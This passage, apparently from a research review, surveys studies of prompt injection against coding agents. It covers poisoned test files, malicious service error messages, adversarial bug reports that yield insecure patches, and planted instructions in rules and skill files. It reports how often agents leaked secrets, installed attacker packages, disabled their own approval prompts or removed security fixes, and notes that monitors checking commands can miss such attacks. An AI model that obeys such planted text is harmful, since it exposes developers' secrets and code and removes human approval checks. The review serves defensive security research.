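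The result is less certain outside Codex. With GPT-5.5 in Codex and no skill files, attacks succeeded in 41.9% of test-running tasks and 23.8% of setup tasks. With GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the two rates were nearly equal, at 13.1% and 12.2%, and with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code they were 12.2% and 7.6%. Running tests had the highest rate in every pairing of model and agent, but the rate was far above that for setup only in Codex.

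### Why test runs leak without a warning

The attack in CIPR only requires the agent to run the planted code. A user who asks for a test run is asking the agent to execute the files that hold the payload, and a human developer who ran the same command would trigger it too. The attack rate therefore depends partly on how often the agent runs the poisoned test. Agents that fix bugs or add features often run a few relevant tests instead of the whole suite, which probably explains the lower attack rates on those tasks. The agents hardly ever warned anyone on these tasks, so caution does not explain the lower rates.

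Setting up the environment is different because the agent has to read the build configuration to find out what to install. In the runs without skill files, the agent opened the planted file in 86% of setups and 72% of test runs. When it opened the file, the secret was sent out in 26% of setups and 51% of test runs, and the agent raised an alert in 36% and 11%, respectively. So the agents running tests had usually seen the planted code and continued with the task.

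The same figures imply that when agents never opened the file, they leaked the secret in about 11 of 22 setups and 12 of 44 test runs. Opening the file was therefore associated with fewer leaks during setup and more during testing. A likely reason for the testing result is that agents open a test file after a test fails, to repair it and run it again.

Two runs on axios, a widely used JavaScript networking library, fit this account. During setup, Codex read the package manifest, noticed a suspicious command that would run at installation, and warned the user before it ran. During testing, Codex treated a poisoned helper file as part of the test tooling, kept repairing and rerunning tests, and leaked the secret without mentioning it.

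The researchers conclude that the agent's goal shapes how it interprets what it reads, because it audits configuration files during setup but runs test files without auditing them during testing. This may be right, but their design can't establish it because the planted file changed along with the task. An unexpected install command in a manifest is a more familiar form of attack than network code in a test helper for a networking library. Separating the two explanations would require planting the same code in the same file for both tasks. Only the comparison among running tests, fixing bugs and adding features keeps the kind of file constant.

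### What a short request changes

To find phrasings that people really use, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu and kept 635. They had a language model score these on features such as length and vagueness, then grouped them into 15 styles. After a pilot experiment, they chose the three styles whose attack rates differed most from those of a plain request. One is very short and indirect, one is chatty, and one is full of typing errors. A language model then rewrote the tasks in each of these styles.

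Agents sent out the secret in 25.8% of runs with the plain request, 20.5% with the short one, 21.1% with the chatty one and 26.5% with the misspelt one. The chosen styles differed from the plain request by up to 10.6 percentage points in the pilot and by at most 5.3 in the main experiment. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because choosing styles by their pilot results favours those whose rates were high or low by chance. After an adjustment for task and skill files, only the short style differed from the plain one at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.036), which is weak evidence when three styles are compared with the same baseline.

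The paper gives two incompatible explanations for the drop. It says in one passage that an agent with a vague request explores the project more thoroughly and so discovers the planted code, and in another that the agent does less work and never reaches it. The second explanation fits the figures better. An agent that discovered the code more often should have warned more often, but alerts fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%. Task completion also fell, from 62.3% to 54.7%, though the completion figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 64.3% in one table and 36.8% in another for the same set of runs.

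In one example, the agent worked on QMK, an open-source keyboard firmware project. It ran 52 commands, including six tests, when asked plainly to add a feature, and 37 commands, including two tests, when given the short version of the request. It opened the poisoned test file both times and warned nobody, but it executed the tests containing the payload only in the longer run.

That example is unusual for its task. Averaged over the three skill conditions, the short request cut leaks from 29% to 13% in setup and from 51% to 42% in test runs. Leaks rose slightly for bugs, from 9% to 11%, and for features, from 14% to 16%. In those two tasks, every phrasing included the full bug report or feature request, so the agent knew what to do even when the developer wrote very little. The short request reduced leaks only where it left the job unclear. It is no protection in practice, since a developer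 whose project is half set up will presumably ask for the rest.

### Hiding places found by search

CIPR assigns the planted code to a fixed kind of file for each task. A real attacker could search for a better place, and Yang and colleagues automated that search. Their program, TrojanForge, finds code that a given task will execute, has a model rank those places by how suspicious a security reviewer would find them, and uses the least suspicious one. It then tests the disguised code on the target agent and revises the disguise until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. TrojanForge succeeded for 384 of 536 combinations of project and type of harm, and the resulting 384 poisoned projects make up their benchmark, TrojanBench.

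Yang and colleagues use "carrier" for the type of harm, not for the file. Their results by type show that the attacks that were hardest to build were also the ones that worked best elsewhere:

| Type of harm | Succeeded against the agent it was built for | Average success on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 74 of 132 (56%) | 59% |
| Deleting files | 72 of 132 (55%) | 63% |
| Altering security settings | 108 of 136 (79%) | 44% |
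| Adding a backdoor | 130 of 136 (96%) | 36% |

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents detect data theft and deletion more readily, so only well-disguised versions of these attacks survive the building process. These attacks also use generic network and file operations, which work much the same way whichever agent runs them, whereas a backdoor has to fit the project's own code. Success also depends on which agent the attack was built against. Data-theft attacks built against Claude Code with Opus 4.8 succeeded on the other three agents 78.6% of the time on average, while those built against the others succeeded on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time.

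Some evidence suggests that the location itself contributes to success. On DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, data theft succeeded 2.9% of the time with a random location and a single attempt at disguise, compared with 76.5% for the full method. That comparison changes the location, the disguise and the number of attempts at once. A narrower test reused the locations found for data theft but planted file-deleting code there, with no further adaptation. It succeeded in 18 of 51 projects with Opus 4.8 and in 16 of 41 with V4-Flash, so a good location remains partly effective when the payload changes.

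Human reviewers would probably look in the same places as the model and leave the same places until late. Five security experts ranked the suspicious locations in 50 of the projects, and their rankings agreed with the model's 98% of the time on the most suspicious location and 84% of the time on the top five.

These success rates can't be compared directly with CIPR's. Every project in TrojanBench contained an attack that had already succeeded against at least one agent, so the benchmark's scores measure how well those attacks work on other agents. CIPR used the same planted code throughout and included failed attacks in its figures.

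### Instructions that arrive while the code runs

In both of these benchmarks, the planted code does its harm once the agent runs it. In *CARI* (Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection), Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that work only if the agent obeys them. The attacker controls one running part of a shared project, such as a test service, and can't touch the victim's files or prompt. When the victim's agent calls that service, it returns an error message with false instructions for fixing the problem.

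The experiments used a small to-do-list application, written in four programming languages. An agent had to repair a failing test of the connection to the application's backend, the server program that stores the to-do items. The attacker controlled the backend's replies. The ten payloads fall into three groups: wasting resources through endless retries, sending out private information, and changing the developer's environment, for example by installing an untrusted package or loosening file permissions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, so in a key-theft trial, a dummy key had to reach the researchers' server.

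The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) with five models running in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness. They succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). The other three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508. None of the five was among the strongest models of October 2026.

Unlike a planted file, a running service can also resend its message after each attempt or choose its message based on what the agent has already done. In the retry attack, resending the message kept agents going for all 100 rounds the attacker had specified and raised average use from about 6,000 tokens to 12 million. That increase depends on the attacker's choice of 100 rounds and a harness with no step limit, so it is a poor guide to token use in a product that stops an agent sooner. In another test, a service that adapted its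 messages to the agent's earlier actions led three models through a sequence of three harmful actions in all 15 of each model's trials.

### The same words in three places

Fu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the text's location, which CIPR does not do. They placed each of three payloads, byte for byte the same, in a debugging document, in a log of the current failure, or in the backend's reply to the agent's own request. The task instructions always directed the agent to the relevant material, so it saw the text in every case. Each figure covers 45 trials in mini-swe-agent.

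| Model | Document | Log | Live reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 35.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 57.8% | 97.8% |

The success rate in this experiment ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending almost entirely on where the text was placed. Text planted in documents can still work, as Kao and colleagues' README lines reached success rates of up to 85% with an earlier Claude model. Those lines read like the setup steps around them. Fu and colleagues' text is written as the diagnosis of a failure, which makes sense in an error reply but looks out of place in a manual. The experiment may therefore have varied the fit between the text and its surroundings as much as the place itself. Testing a text written for a README in the same places would show how much of the difference comes from that fit.

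The live reply has another advantage because its message appears to explain why the test the agent has been told to make pass is failing. The agent can ignore a paragraph in a document without creating more work for itself, but if it ignores the only explanation it has been given for the failure, it has to find another.

### Commercial harnesses and changed wording

Fu and colleagues repeated all ten attacks on the Python application in two commercial harnesses, with default settings that let commands run without human approval. For GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code.

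Most of the fall comes from three payloads: collecting account information, loosening file permissions, and adding an access key that would let an outsider log in. The last two never succeeded in either product. Without these three, GPT-5.4-mini's average is nearly the same in mini-swe-agent (88.6%) and Codex (85.7%). Claude Code also resisted theft of login and service keys somewhat better, though it still succeeded in more than half of the trials. Sending out the machine's network address and deleting the agent's own history worked every time in both products.

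The three resisted payloads had named sensitive commands or files explicitly. When the researchers asked for the same actions in more general language, success rates rose from 0–13% to 33–73%, so the products' resistance depended at least partly on the wording of the request. With 15 trials per payload, the exact rates are uncertain, but even the smallest of the six increases, from 0 of 15 to 5 of 15, is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.04 by Fisher's test).

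These results also bear on the dispute over how much the harness matters. The 39-point fall for Sonnet 4.5 is more than four times the largest harness effect in Yang and colleagues' tests. But Yang and colleagues compared four full agent products with each other, while Fu and colleagues compared a product with a bare research tool. A model is not always safer in a commercial harness than in a bare one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 did harm on far more tasks in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. Fu and colleagues paired each product with a model from the same company, which may have improved safety.

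### The error message that every agent caught

*CARI* conflicts with a result from Bagmar and Saraf, whose agents caught a malicious package suggestion in an error message in every run. Both studies put the attack in program output. Their results differ most on the payload they share, installing a package the attacker chose. In *CARI*, this attack succeeded in 14 of 15 trials in Codex and 15 of 15 in Claude Code.

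The type of payload therefore can't explain the difference, and the harness and model can't explain much of it. Both studies ran GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, though the versions of Codex may have differed. The agent caught the suggestion in all 10 of Bagmar and Saraf's runs but installed the package in 14 of Fu and colleagues' 15 trials. The studies also scored runs differently. An agent that raised a warning and then installed the package anyway could count as a catch in one study and as a successful attack in the other, but such runs would have to be very common to account for a gap this large.

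Wording is a more plausible explanation. Bagmar and Saraf's error message suggests a package, while the messages in *CARI* present the harmful action as the one required step, claim to come from the test system, and rule out other repairs. The rewording test confirms that phrasing affects how commercial agents respond, but it supports this explanation only indirectly because it made sensitive requests less explicit rather than turning an order into a suggestion.

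An agent could also find one message implausible more easily than the other. An agent setting up a project has just read the list of required packages, and a new name in an error message doesn't match it. An agent repairing a connection to someone else's service has less to check the service's message against, and services normally report what they need. The task itself may add to this difference. In CIPR, Codex warned the user far more often during setup than during test runs. Bagmar and Saraf's agents were doing setup, while Fu and colleagues' agents were repairing a failing test.

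The two studies differed in wording, plausibility and task, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the different results. The perfect score on one error message is weak evidence that agents are wary of program output in general, because agents often obeyed it in *CARI*. A direct test would swap the messages between the two projects and run GPT-5.4-mini on both in the same version of Codex.

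## Experiments that edit the issue or bug report

An agent can compare a line planted in a README or an error message with the task the user set. When the line is planted in the issue, the agent has nothing to compare it with, because the issue is the task description.

Issues are bug reports and feature requests that outsiders can post on most projects' public pages, and developers now pass them straight to agents. A request that would look odd in a setup guide can look like an ordinary requirement in an issue. Having the model give some sources more authority than others doesn't help much, because in several of the experiments below the issue text was part of the user's own message and so had the user's authority. Real attackers have tried this too. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 attacks in hidden text on GitHub, including bait issues.

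In most of these experiments, the attacker wants the agent to write insecure code that the project then adopts. In IssueTrojanBench, the attacker instead wants the agent to do something harmful on the developer's machine while it works on the issue.

### A short addition to a programming task

Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, tested models without a harness. They added less than 500 bytes of instructions to requests for short Python functions, then checked whether the models wrote code that worked but contained a security flaw. The requests came from HumanEval, a standard test of 164 programming problems. They chose three flaws that can be added to almost any function: setting a fixed seed for the random number generator, which makes its output predictable; printing details of the system; and using up more memory each time the code runs.

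Five of the seven models, all but Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, wrote each flaw more than 95% of the time. The stronger models lost little accuracy on HumanEval's own tests, and some passed more often with an addition than without one.

The models with the best HumanEval scores also followed the malicious additions best, so Heibel and Lowd doubt that larger models will solve the problem. Some of the weaker models' failures were incomplete attempts rather than signs of caution. GPT-3.5, for example, often wrote only half of the memory leak.

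A second test used more serious flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of security weaknesses. It covered eight weaknesses in 16 scenarios, with one attempt per scenario. Every model wrote the flaw in at least 12 of the 16 scenarios, and GPT-4o wrote it in all of them. Heibel and Lowd did not check whether this code was otherwise correct.

The paper points out that the attack needs no trick to get around safety training, because setting a random seed or adding to a list is normal in the right place. The models had no sign that anyone but the user had written the added text. The experiment therefore shows that models will write insecure code when the request sounds ordinary, but it doesn't test whether they can tell an outsider's request from the user's.

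### Insecure patches that pass the tests

Agents that repair real projects have more chances to notice a problem because they read the surrounding code and run its tests. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, tested 12 pairings of three research agents and four models on SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check the fix. They added to each issue a suggestion that presented an insecure practice as helpful, for example as a way to make debugging easier. The attacker had one attempt per issue and knew nothing about the agent's internals.

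Peng and colleagues call the result a "functionally correct yet vulnerable" (FCV) patch. A patch counted as a success only if it fixed the original bug, passed all the tests and contained the particular weakness the attacker wanted. They used only issues that the same pairing had already solved without an attack. The averages below give each pairing equal weight.

| Weakness the attacker wanted | Lowest and highest success rate | Average of 12 pairings |
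|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in an accessible file, such as a log (CWE-538) | 15.0% to 56.3% | 37% |
| Unsafe text in a web page (CWE-79) | 0% to 27.4% | 5% |
| Running input as code (CWE-94) | 0% to 13.8% | 3% |
| Unsafe database queries (CWE-89) | 0% to 2.8% | 1% |

The attack worked well for only one of the four weaknesses. In OpenHands, an open-source agent, GPT-5 mini wrote sensitive data to a file in 40.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 55.6%. The GPT-5 mini rate fits 22 successes on 54 issues, which would give a 95% interval of 29% to 54%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between weaknesses to how natural each request looks. Agents often add logging when they fix a bug, but training has taught them to avoid running input as code.

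Like Heibel and Lowd, they also conclude that more capable models are more at risk because they follow instructions better. Averaged over all four weaknesses, attacks succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4, at 14.0%. But that average combines about 55% on sensitive data with less than 1% on the other three, where Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant of the four models. Its results are better described as refusing requests it recognised as dangerous and accepting the sensitive-data request, which looked like ordinary debugging.

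Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models under test, was also used to judge whether each patch contained the weakness, and false positives would inflate the results. The clean runs put a rough limit on this error. Qwen3-Coder flagged one of the four weaknesses after at most 6.0% of issues without an attack, compared with 18.1% to 62.9% when it checked for any of the four after an attack. The margin is small for some pairings. In a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder in Mini-SWE-Agent, the sensitive-data weakness appeared in 9.5% of clean runs and 19.0% of attacked runs, so about half of the attacked rate may be unrelated to the attack.

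Peng and colleagues also asked whether someone watching the agent could see the attack taking effect. They recorded clean runs up to the step before the patch, inserted the malicious suggestion next to the issue at the start of the record, and let the model write the patch. The suggestion therefore had no influence on the visible work before the patch. The attack still succeeded in 47.5% of cases with Kimi-K2, compared with 54.2% in normal attacked runs, and in 25.0% with Qwen3-Coder, compared with 19.0%.

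The paper attributes this to contamination of the model's internal state, which it acknowledges it did not examine. The suggestion was still in the prompt when the model wrote the patch, which is enough to explain the result. Under either explanation, a monitor that checks which files the agent opens and which commands it runs may find nothing wrong until the patch appears. A general instruction to write secure code helped only a little, lowering Kimi-K2's rate from 54.2% to 43.3% and Qwen3-Coder's from 19.0% to 17.9%.

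### Why functional tests miss the flaw

SWE-bench checks that a patch fixes the bug by running tests that failed before the fix, and that it doesn't break anything else by running tests that already passed. These tests don't check whether the patch added anything unnecessary.

Tests can miss a security flaw in two ways. They may run the insecure code without checking its effects. For example, if a patch repairs a login page but also writes passwords to a log, the tests confirm that users can log in, but no test reads the log. The tests may also never run the insecure code. A patch passes if the program gives the expected output for every input in the test suite, so an attacker can still make the program behave as they want on an input outside the suite. Such an input always exists, because real test suites cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

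*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWExploit, an attack that exploits the second of these gaps. It adds false evidence, such as an invented error trace, to a genuine issue, which leads the agent to add code that runs only on inputs the attacker chooses. Most of the original report stays in place so that the agent still fixes the real bug. The attack is adaptive, revising the issue up to ten times in response to the agent's patches. In tests of Claude and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, up to 91% of the patches that passed the tests contained the flaw.

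The gap also exists without an attacker. Peng and colleagues judged 4.3% to 6.0% of the test-passing patches that Mini-SWE-Agent wrote for unaltered issues to be vulnerable, depending on the model. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* gave 12 agent set-ups 186 feature requests from real projects and found that all 12 performed poorly on security. Human programmers had implemented these requests insecurely, so they were harder than average.

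*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to restore missing code in LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server. Its version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests because the server returned files from anywhere on its disk. The correct fix restricts the server to one folder, which none of the tested models did. The task description specified how to read a file but not which files were off limits, so an agent that followed it exactly produced an insecure program.

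### Bug reports written to mislead

SWExploit adapts each issue to the agent it attacks. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SWEADV, a fixed benchmark intended to work on any agent. It contains five malicious versions of each of 150 SWE-bench issues, for 750 in total. The five versions target command execution, unsafe data loading, writing files to locations the attacker chooses, slowing the program until it is unusable, and weak protection of sensitive values.

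Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the malicious versions of the issues, presenting each flaw as maintenance work and using function names that the researchers' software had generated to match the project's style. The researchers then ran the mini-swe-agent harness, also with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on each altered issue. They kept the issue only if the resulting patch contained the flaw and the program used the flawed code. Otherwise, Gemini tried again. Every issue in SWEADV had therefore already worked on one model, as had every project in TrojanBench, and this selection raises the success rates.

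The attack succeeded 51.7% of the time on average against three other models in the same harness, with averages between 48.5% and 54.0% for GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. An attack counted as successful only if the patch passed the tests and connected the flaw to the repaired code. Trad and colleagues also ran the patched programs in containers to confirm that the flaws could be triggered, which is stronger evidence than having a language model assess the code.

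GPT-5 mini in Mini-SWE-Agent followed Peng and colleagues' suggestion to run input as code in only 1.8% of cases, but produced a working flaw in about half of its SWEADV runs. Part of the difference must be because SWEADV selected issues that had already worked. Wording probably explains some of it too, since Peng and colleagues added a suggestion at the end of the issue, whereas SWEADV makes the flaw part of the requirements and can support it with a false error trace. Commands also worked better than suggestions in Kao and colleagues' README files. The exact flaws differed as well, so this comparison can't show how much the wording contributed.

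Automatic checks missed many of these patches. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the successful attacks, and Bandit, a similar program, flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. Language models that read the issue before the repair classified it correctly 62.3% of the time. Combining evidence from the issue and the patch raised accuracy only to 65.9%.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, used new bug reports instead of altering existing ones. They point out that malicious reports are easier to mass-produce than malicious code contributions and receive less scrutiny. A model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card wrote the reports that needed knowledge of the target project. The researchers developed their attacks on Django, a widely used Python web framework, then repeated them automatically on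 other projects.

The study tested SWE-agent on 51 bug reports that used five tactics. Two of the tactics only waste time, by asking for irrelevant work or describing problems that don't matter. The other three are meant to leak secrets from the servers that run a project's tests, add a vulnerable piece of code, or remove an earlier security fix. SWE-agent wrote the patch the attacker wanted for 90% of the reports (95% interval: about 79% to 96%). This figure includes the time-wasting tactics, so it isn't the rate at which SWE-agent made projects insecure.

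One of the reports said that a recent change to Django rejected legitimate web pages and asked for its removal. The report named the security vulnerability the change had fixed. Llama Guard 4, a filter for malicious text, did not flag the report, and GPT-4.1-mini classified it as suitable for automatic repair. SWE-agent then removed the fix. GitHub Copilot's code review withheld its three comments because of low confidence, and CodeQL, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, did not flag the removal.

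Nothing was hidden from any of these checks, which suggests that the failure was one of judgement. Llama Guard screens for unsafe content and attempts to manipulate a model, and this report contained neither. Maintainers regularly receive complaints that a new check is too strict, and some of those complaints are right. Judging this complaint required weighing the inconvenience against the vulnerability, which is normally a maintainer's job.

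The best filter blocked 47% of all the reports before the agent saw them. Checks on the finished patches were effective in 58% of cases, often with a person's help. Przymus and colleagues emphasise that an attacker can produce another report for almost nothing, while the project has to pay for each repair attempt and review.

### Issues that ask for an action

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested commercial agents with issues containing instructions to do something harmful during the work. They made 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests. They ran each variant in six configurations of Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

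Vaughan (2026), in a blog post also titled *IssueTrojanBench*, gives the rates for each type of action. The post is a secondary source, so these rates need to be checked against the paper, although they average to the published total.

| Unsafe action | Share of runs in which the agent carried it out |
|---|---|
| Installing an invented package with a plausible name | 96.6% |
| Changing the agent's configuration so that it stops asking for approval | 84.7% |
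| Creating a hidden script that contacts the attacker's server | 59.8% |
| Starting an excessive number of parallel processes | 24.9% |

The high rate for packages fits Bagmar and Saraf's finding that agents are better at catching misspelt names than at catching untrusted sources. An invented name unlike any real one has no misspelling to catch. The configuration attack could do more lasting damage than the others, because an agent that has stopped asking for approval will not ask during the next task either.

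The researchers delivered the requests in six formats: the issue itself, comments on it, comments in the source code, linked websites, PDF attachments, and alt text, the written description attached to an image. Requests in the other five formats succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for alt text. According to Vaughan, the agents treated alt text as an untrusted source. Agents rarely judge a request by its source, and these agents evidently did not apply the same caution to PDFs or strangers' comments. Translating the request, capitalising it or shrinking the font made no measurable difference.

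The success rate varied widely by model: 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 refused every request for a hidden script or excessive processes but accepted most of the package installations and configuration changes. Vaughan reports that it accepted 83.3% of the package installations and 69.4% of the configuration changes. Those rates are slightly too low to fit its overall rate and may describe only some of the variants. In Peng and colleagues' earlier experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly refused recognisably dangerous requests and accepted ones that looked routine.

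Changing the harness apparently made no difference. According to Hyrax (2026), Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.1% in both Cursor and Claude Code, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 84.8% in both Cursor and Codex Desktop. Independent runs would normally differ by about two points in samples of this size. Either the secondary accounts give each model's combined rate for both products, or the outcome was nearly fixed for each kind of request, in which case many of the 4,176 runs would be close to repeats of one another.

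In the remaining 1,400 runs, the model itself stopped the action. Vaughan reports 1,160 explicit refusals and 240 cases in which the model treated the source as untrustworthy, and the harness stopped none. Singh and colleagues are a little more cautious in their abstract, where they attribute the rejections "almost entirely" to the models. The agents ran autonomously, with no person to answer an approval prompt, so the harness had little chance to stop anything. The result shows that harnesses add little protection in autonomous use, but not what they would do with approvals switched on or network access switched off. The researchers also tried putting boundary markers around untrusted text, which offered little protection.

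### Six meanings of success

The success rates in these studies range from almost 0% to more than 95%, partly because each study counts something different.

| Study | What counted as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heibel and Lowd | The model wrote the flaw | All HumanEval requests | Over 95% in five of seven models |
| Chen and colleagues | The patch contained the flaw | Patches that passed the tests | Up to 91% |
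| Peng and colleagues | The patch passed the tests, and a model found the intended flaw | Issues the agent had solved without an attack | 0% to 56.3% |
| Trad and colleagues | The patch passed the tests, and the program used the intended flaw | All altered issues | 51.7% on average |
| Przymus and colleagues | The patch did what the attacker wanted, including time-wasting | All malicious reports | 90% |
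| Singh and colleagues | The agent carried out the unsafe action | All runs | 66.5% |

The choice of denominator can change a result considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands produced a patch that passed the tests but was vulnerable for 55.6% of the attacked issues. It produced a passing patch for 77.8% of the issues, so 71.4% of its passing patches (55.6 / 77.8) were vulnerable. The 71.4% is the figure to compare with Chen and colleagues' 91%.

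The choice of target matters even more. Chen and colleagues adapted the methods of Peng and Przymus, and neither scored above 20% in their experiments. Their definition of success requires one particular piece of vulnerable code that the program can reach, while a method designed to produce any patch that helps an attacker can score 90% when any such patch counts. The low scores may also reflect how well Chen and colleagues adapted the methods.

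None of these definitions depends on whether the agent warns the user. An agent that made the change but described the risk in its summary would count as a failure in all six studies, even though a maintainer who read the summary could reject the patch. *CodeIPI*, from Inspect Evals, also plants instructions in issue text but scores detection separately.

These experiments have many runs but cover a narrow range of issues, projects and prompts. All 696 variants in IssueTrojanBench come from six issues in two projects, and Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* used the same developer prompt in every run. The three studies built on SWE-bench have many more issues, but these come from a small group of well-known Python projects whose code and past fixes the models have probably seen in training. SWEADV's 750 issues are five versions of 150 tasks.

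The models are also out of date. Peng and colleagues used models from 2025, Singh and colleagues used models from early 2026, and stronger ones had replaced all of them by October 2026. The older results give conflicting hints about how the replacements would behave. Heibel and Lowd found that better programmers were easier to exploit, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the more obvious dangers in later studies. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote insecure LocalAI code, so a newer model can still miss an unwritten security requirement, though no attacker was involved. SWEADV's issues are set in advance, so testing current models on them would show directly whether the 51.7% still holds.

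## Experiments with rules files, skill files and tool descriptions

Rules files, skill files and tool descriptions tell a coding agent how to work, and the harness puts them into the prompt as instructions for the model to follow. Unlike an issue, which describes one task, they stay in use across tasks, so a corrupted line in one of them can affect the agent again in every later session.

A malicious instruction is also harder to recognise in a skill file than in a web page or a log. Web pages and logs normally describe things, so an order in one is suspicious, whereas a skill file consists entirely of orders. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that this weakens the common defences of ranking sources by authority and separating instructions from data. The agent has to work out which of the skill file's many instructions is malicious.

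Users are unlikely to notice a malicious instruction in a skill file before an agent reads it. They install skills from public marketplaces much as they install packages, and the presentation-editing skill in Schmotz and colleagues' tests is 253,002 characters long, about half the length of a novel.

### Rules files in the editors of 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested rules files around May 2025 in two coding editors, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code. They took five rules files from a popular public collection and paired each with a suitable GitHub project, two in Python and one each in TypeScript, C++ and JavaScript. Each test inserted one of 314 payloads into a rules file. The payloads came from Atomic Red Team, an open library of attack commands that security teams run to check their monitoring. The payloads cover 70 techniques in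 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The researchers removed words like "steal" from the descriptions and presented each action as a compulsory step. They then asked the editor to reorganise the project according to the rules file, with automatic approval of commands switched on. In Cursor's Auto mode, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project they also compared models:

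| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | 83.4% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in another table) | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. Vulnerability differed between the two editors by 17 percentage points for Claude and at least 33 for Gemini, so this older study supports the view that the harness matters.

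A program compared the words of each executed command with those of the command the attacker intended, and counted the attack as successful if they overlapped by at least a fifth. Two people checked 339 results by hand and found the program right in 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share holds for the project where attacks succeeded most often, the whole action happened in about 75% of its tests.

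Two small follow-ups in Cursor, with 20 payloads each, show that the attack depended on the planted text looking like a rule. A plain mention of the same action in the same file had almost no effect. The standard text worked 15 times out of 20, but it never worked without the heading that made the step compulsory, and a bare version with little context worked once. Changing the developer's request made little difference. The attack still worked 15 to 19 times out of 20, even when the request left out any mention of the rules file or set an entirely different task.

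Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could get the agent to write the harmful command into the project's own code. It did so in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would trigger the command without the agent having to ask for approval.

The study provides little evidence about whether agents noticed anything wrong, because the researchers couldn't record the editors' reasoning. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests. In those tests, it may have distrusted the planted step or just passed over it.

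### The same line under two policies

The benchmark that Schmotz and colleagues published in February 2026 has 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with a user's task. In 76 pairings, the planted instruction is to do something no user would want, such as delete every file or encrypt files for ransom. Schmotz and colleagues call these injections "obvious". In the other 126 pairings, the harm depends on the context.

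Suppose a skill for editing slides contains the line "When you finish, save a copy of the presentation to the shared team drive." The skill and the policies below are invented.

| Policy in the system prompt | Status of the line | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Store all finished presentations on the team drive. | Legitimate | Save the copy |
| Client files must stay in the project folder. | Violation | Leave the file where it is and tell the user |
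| None | Unknown | Ask, or finish the slides and mention the line |

Because the skill file's wording is identical in all three cases, a filter that reads only that file must give the same verdict each time, so it is wrong under one of the two policies. Ranking the sources helps with the second policy, because the system prompt forbids the copy. Ranking doesn't help when there is no policy, just as it doesn't stop an altered package name in a README.

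For each context-dependent instruction, Schmotz and colleagues wrote one policy that permits the action and one that forbids it, and they also ran the agent with no policy. A language model judged success from the agent's output, files and command history. The forbidding policies usually lowered the success rate but never brought it to zero. The table below shows the other results for eight of the models. A high rate is bad in the first two columns and good in the last.

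| Harness and model | "Obvious" harm | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, policy permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% |
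| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% |

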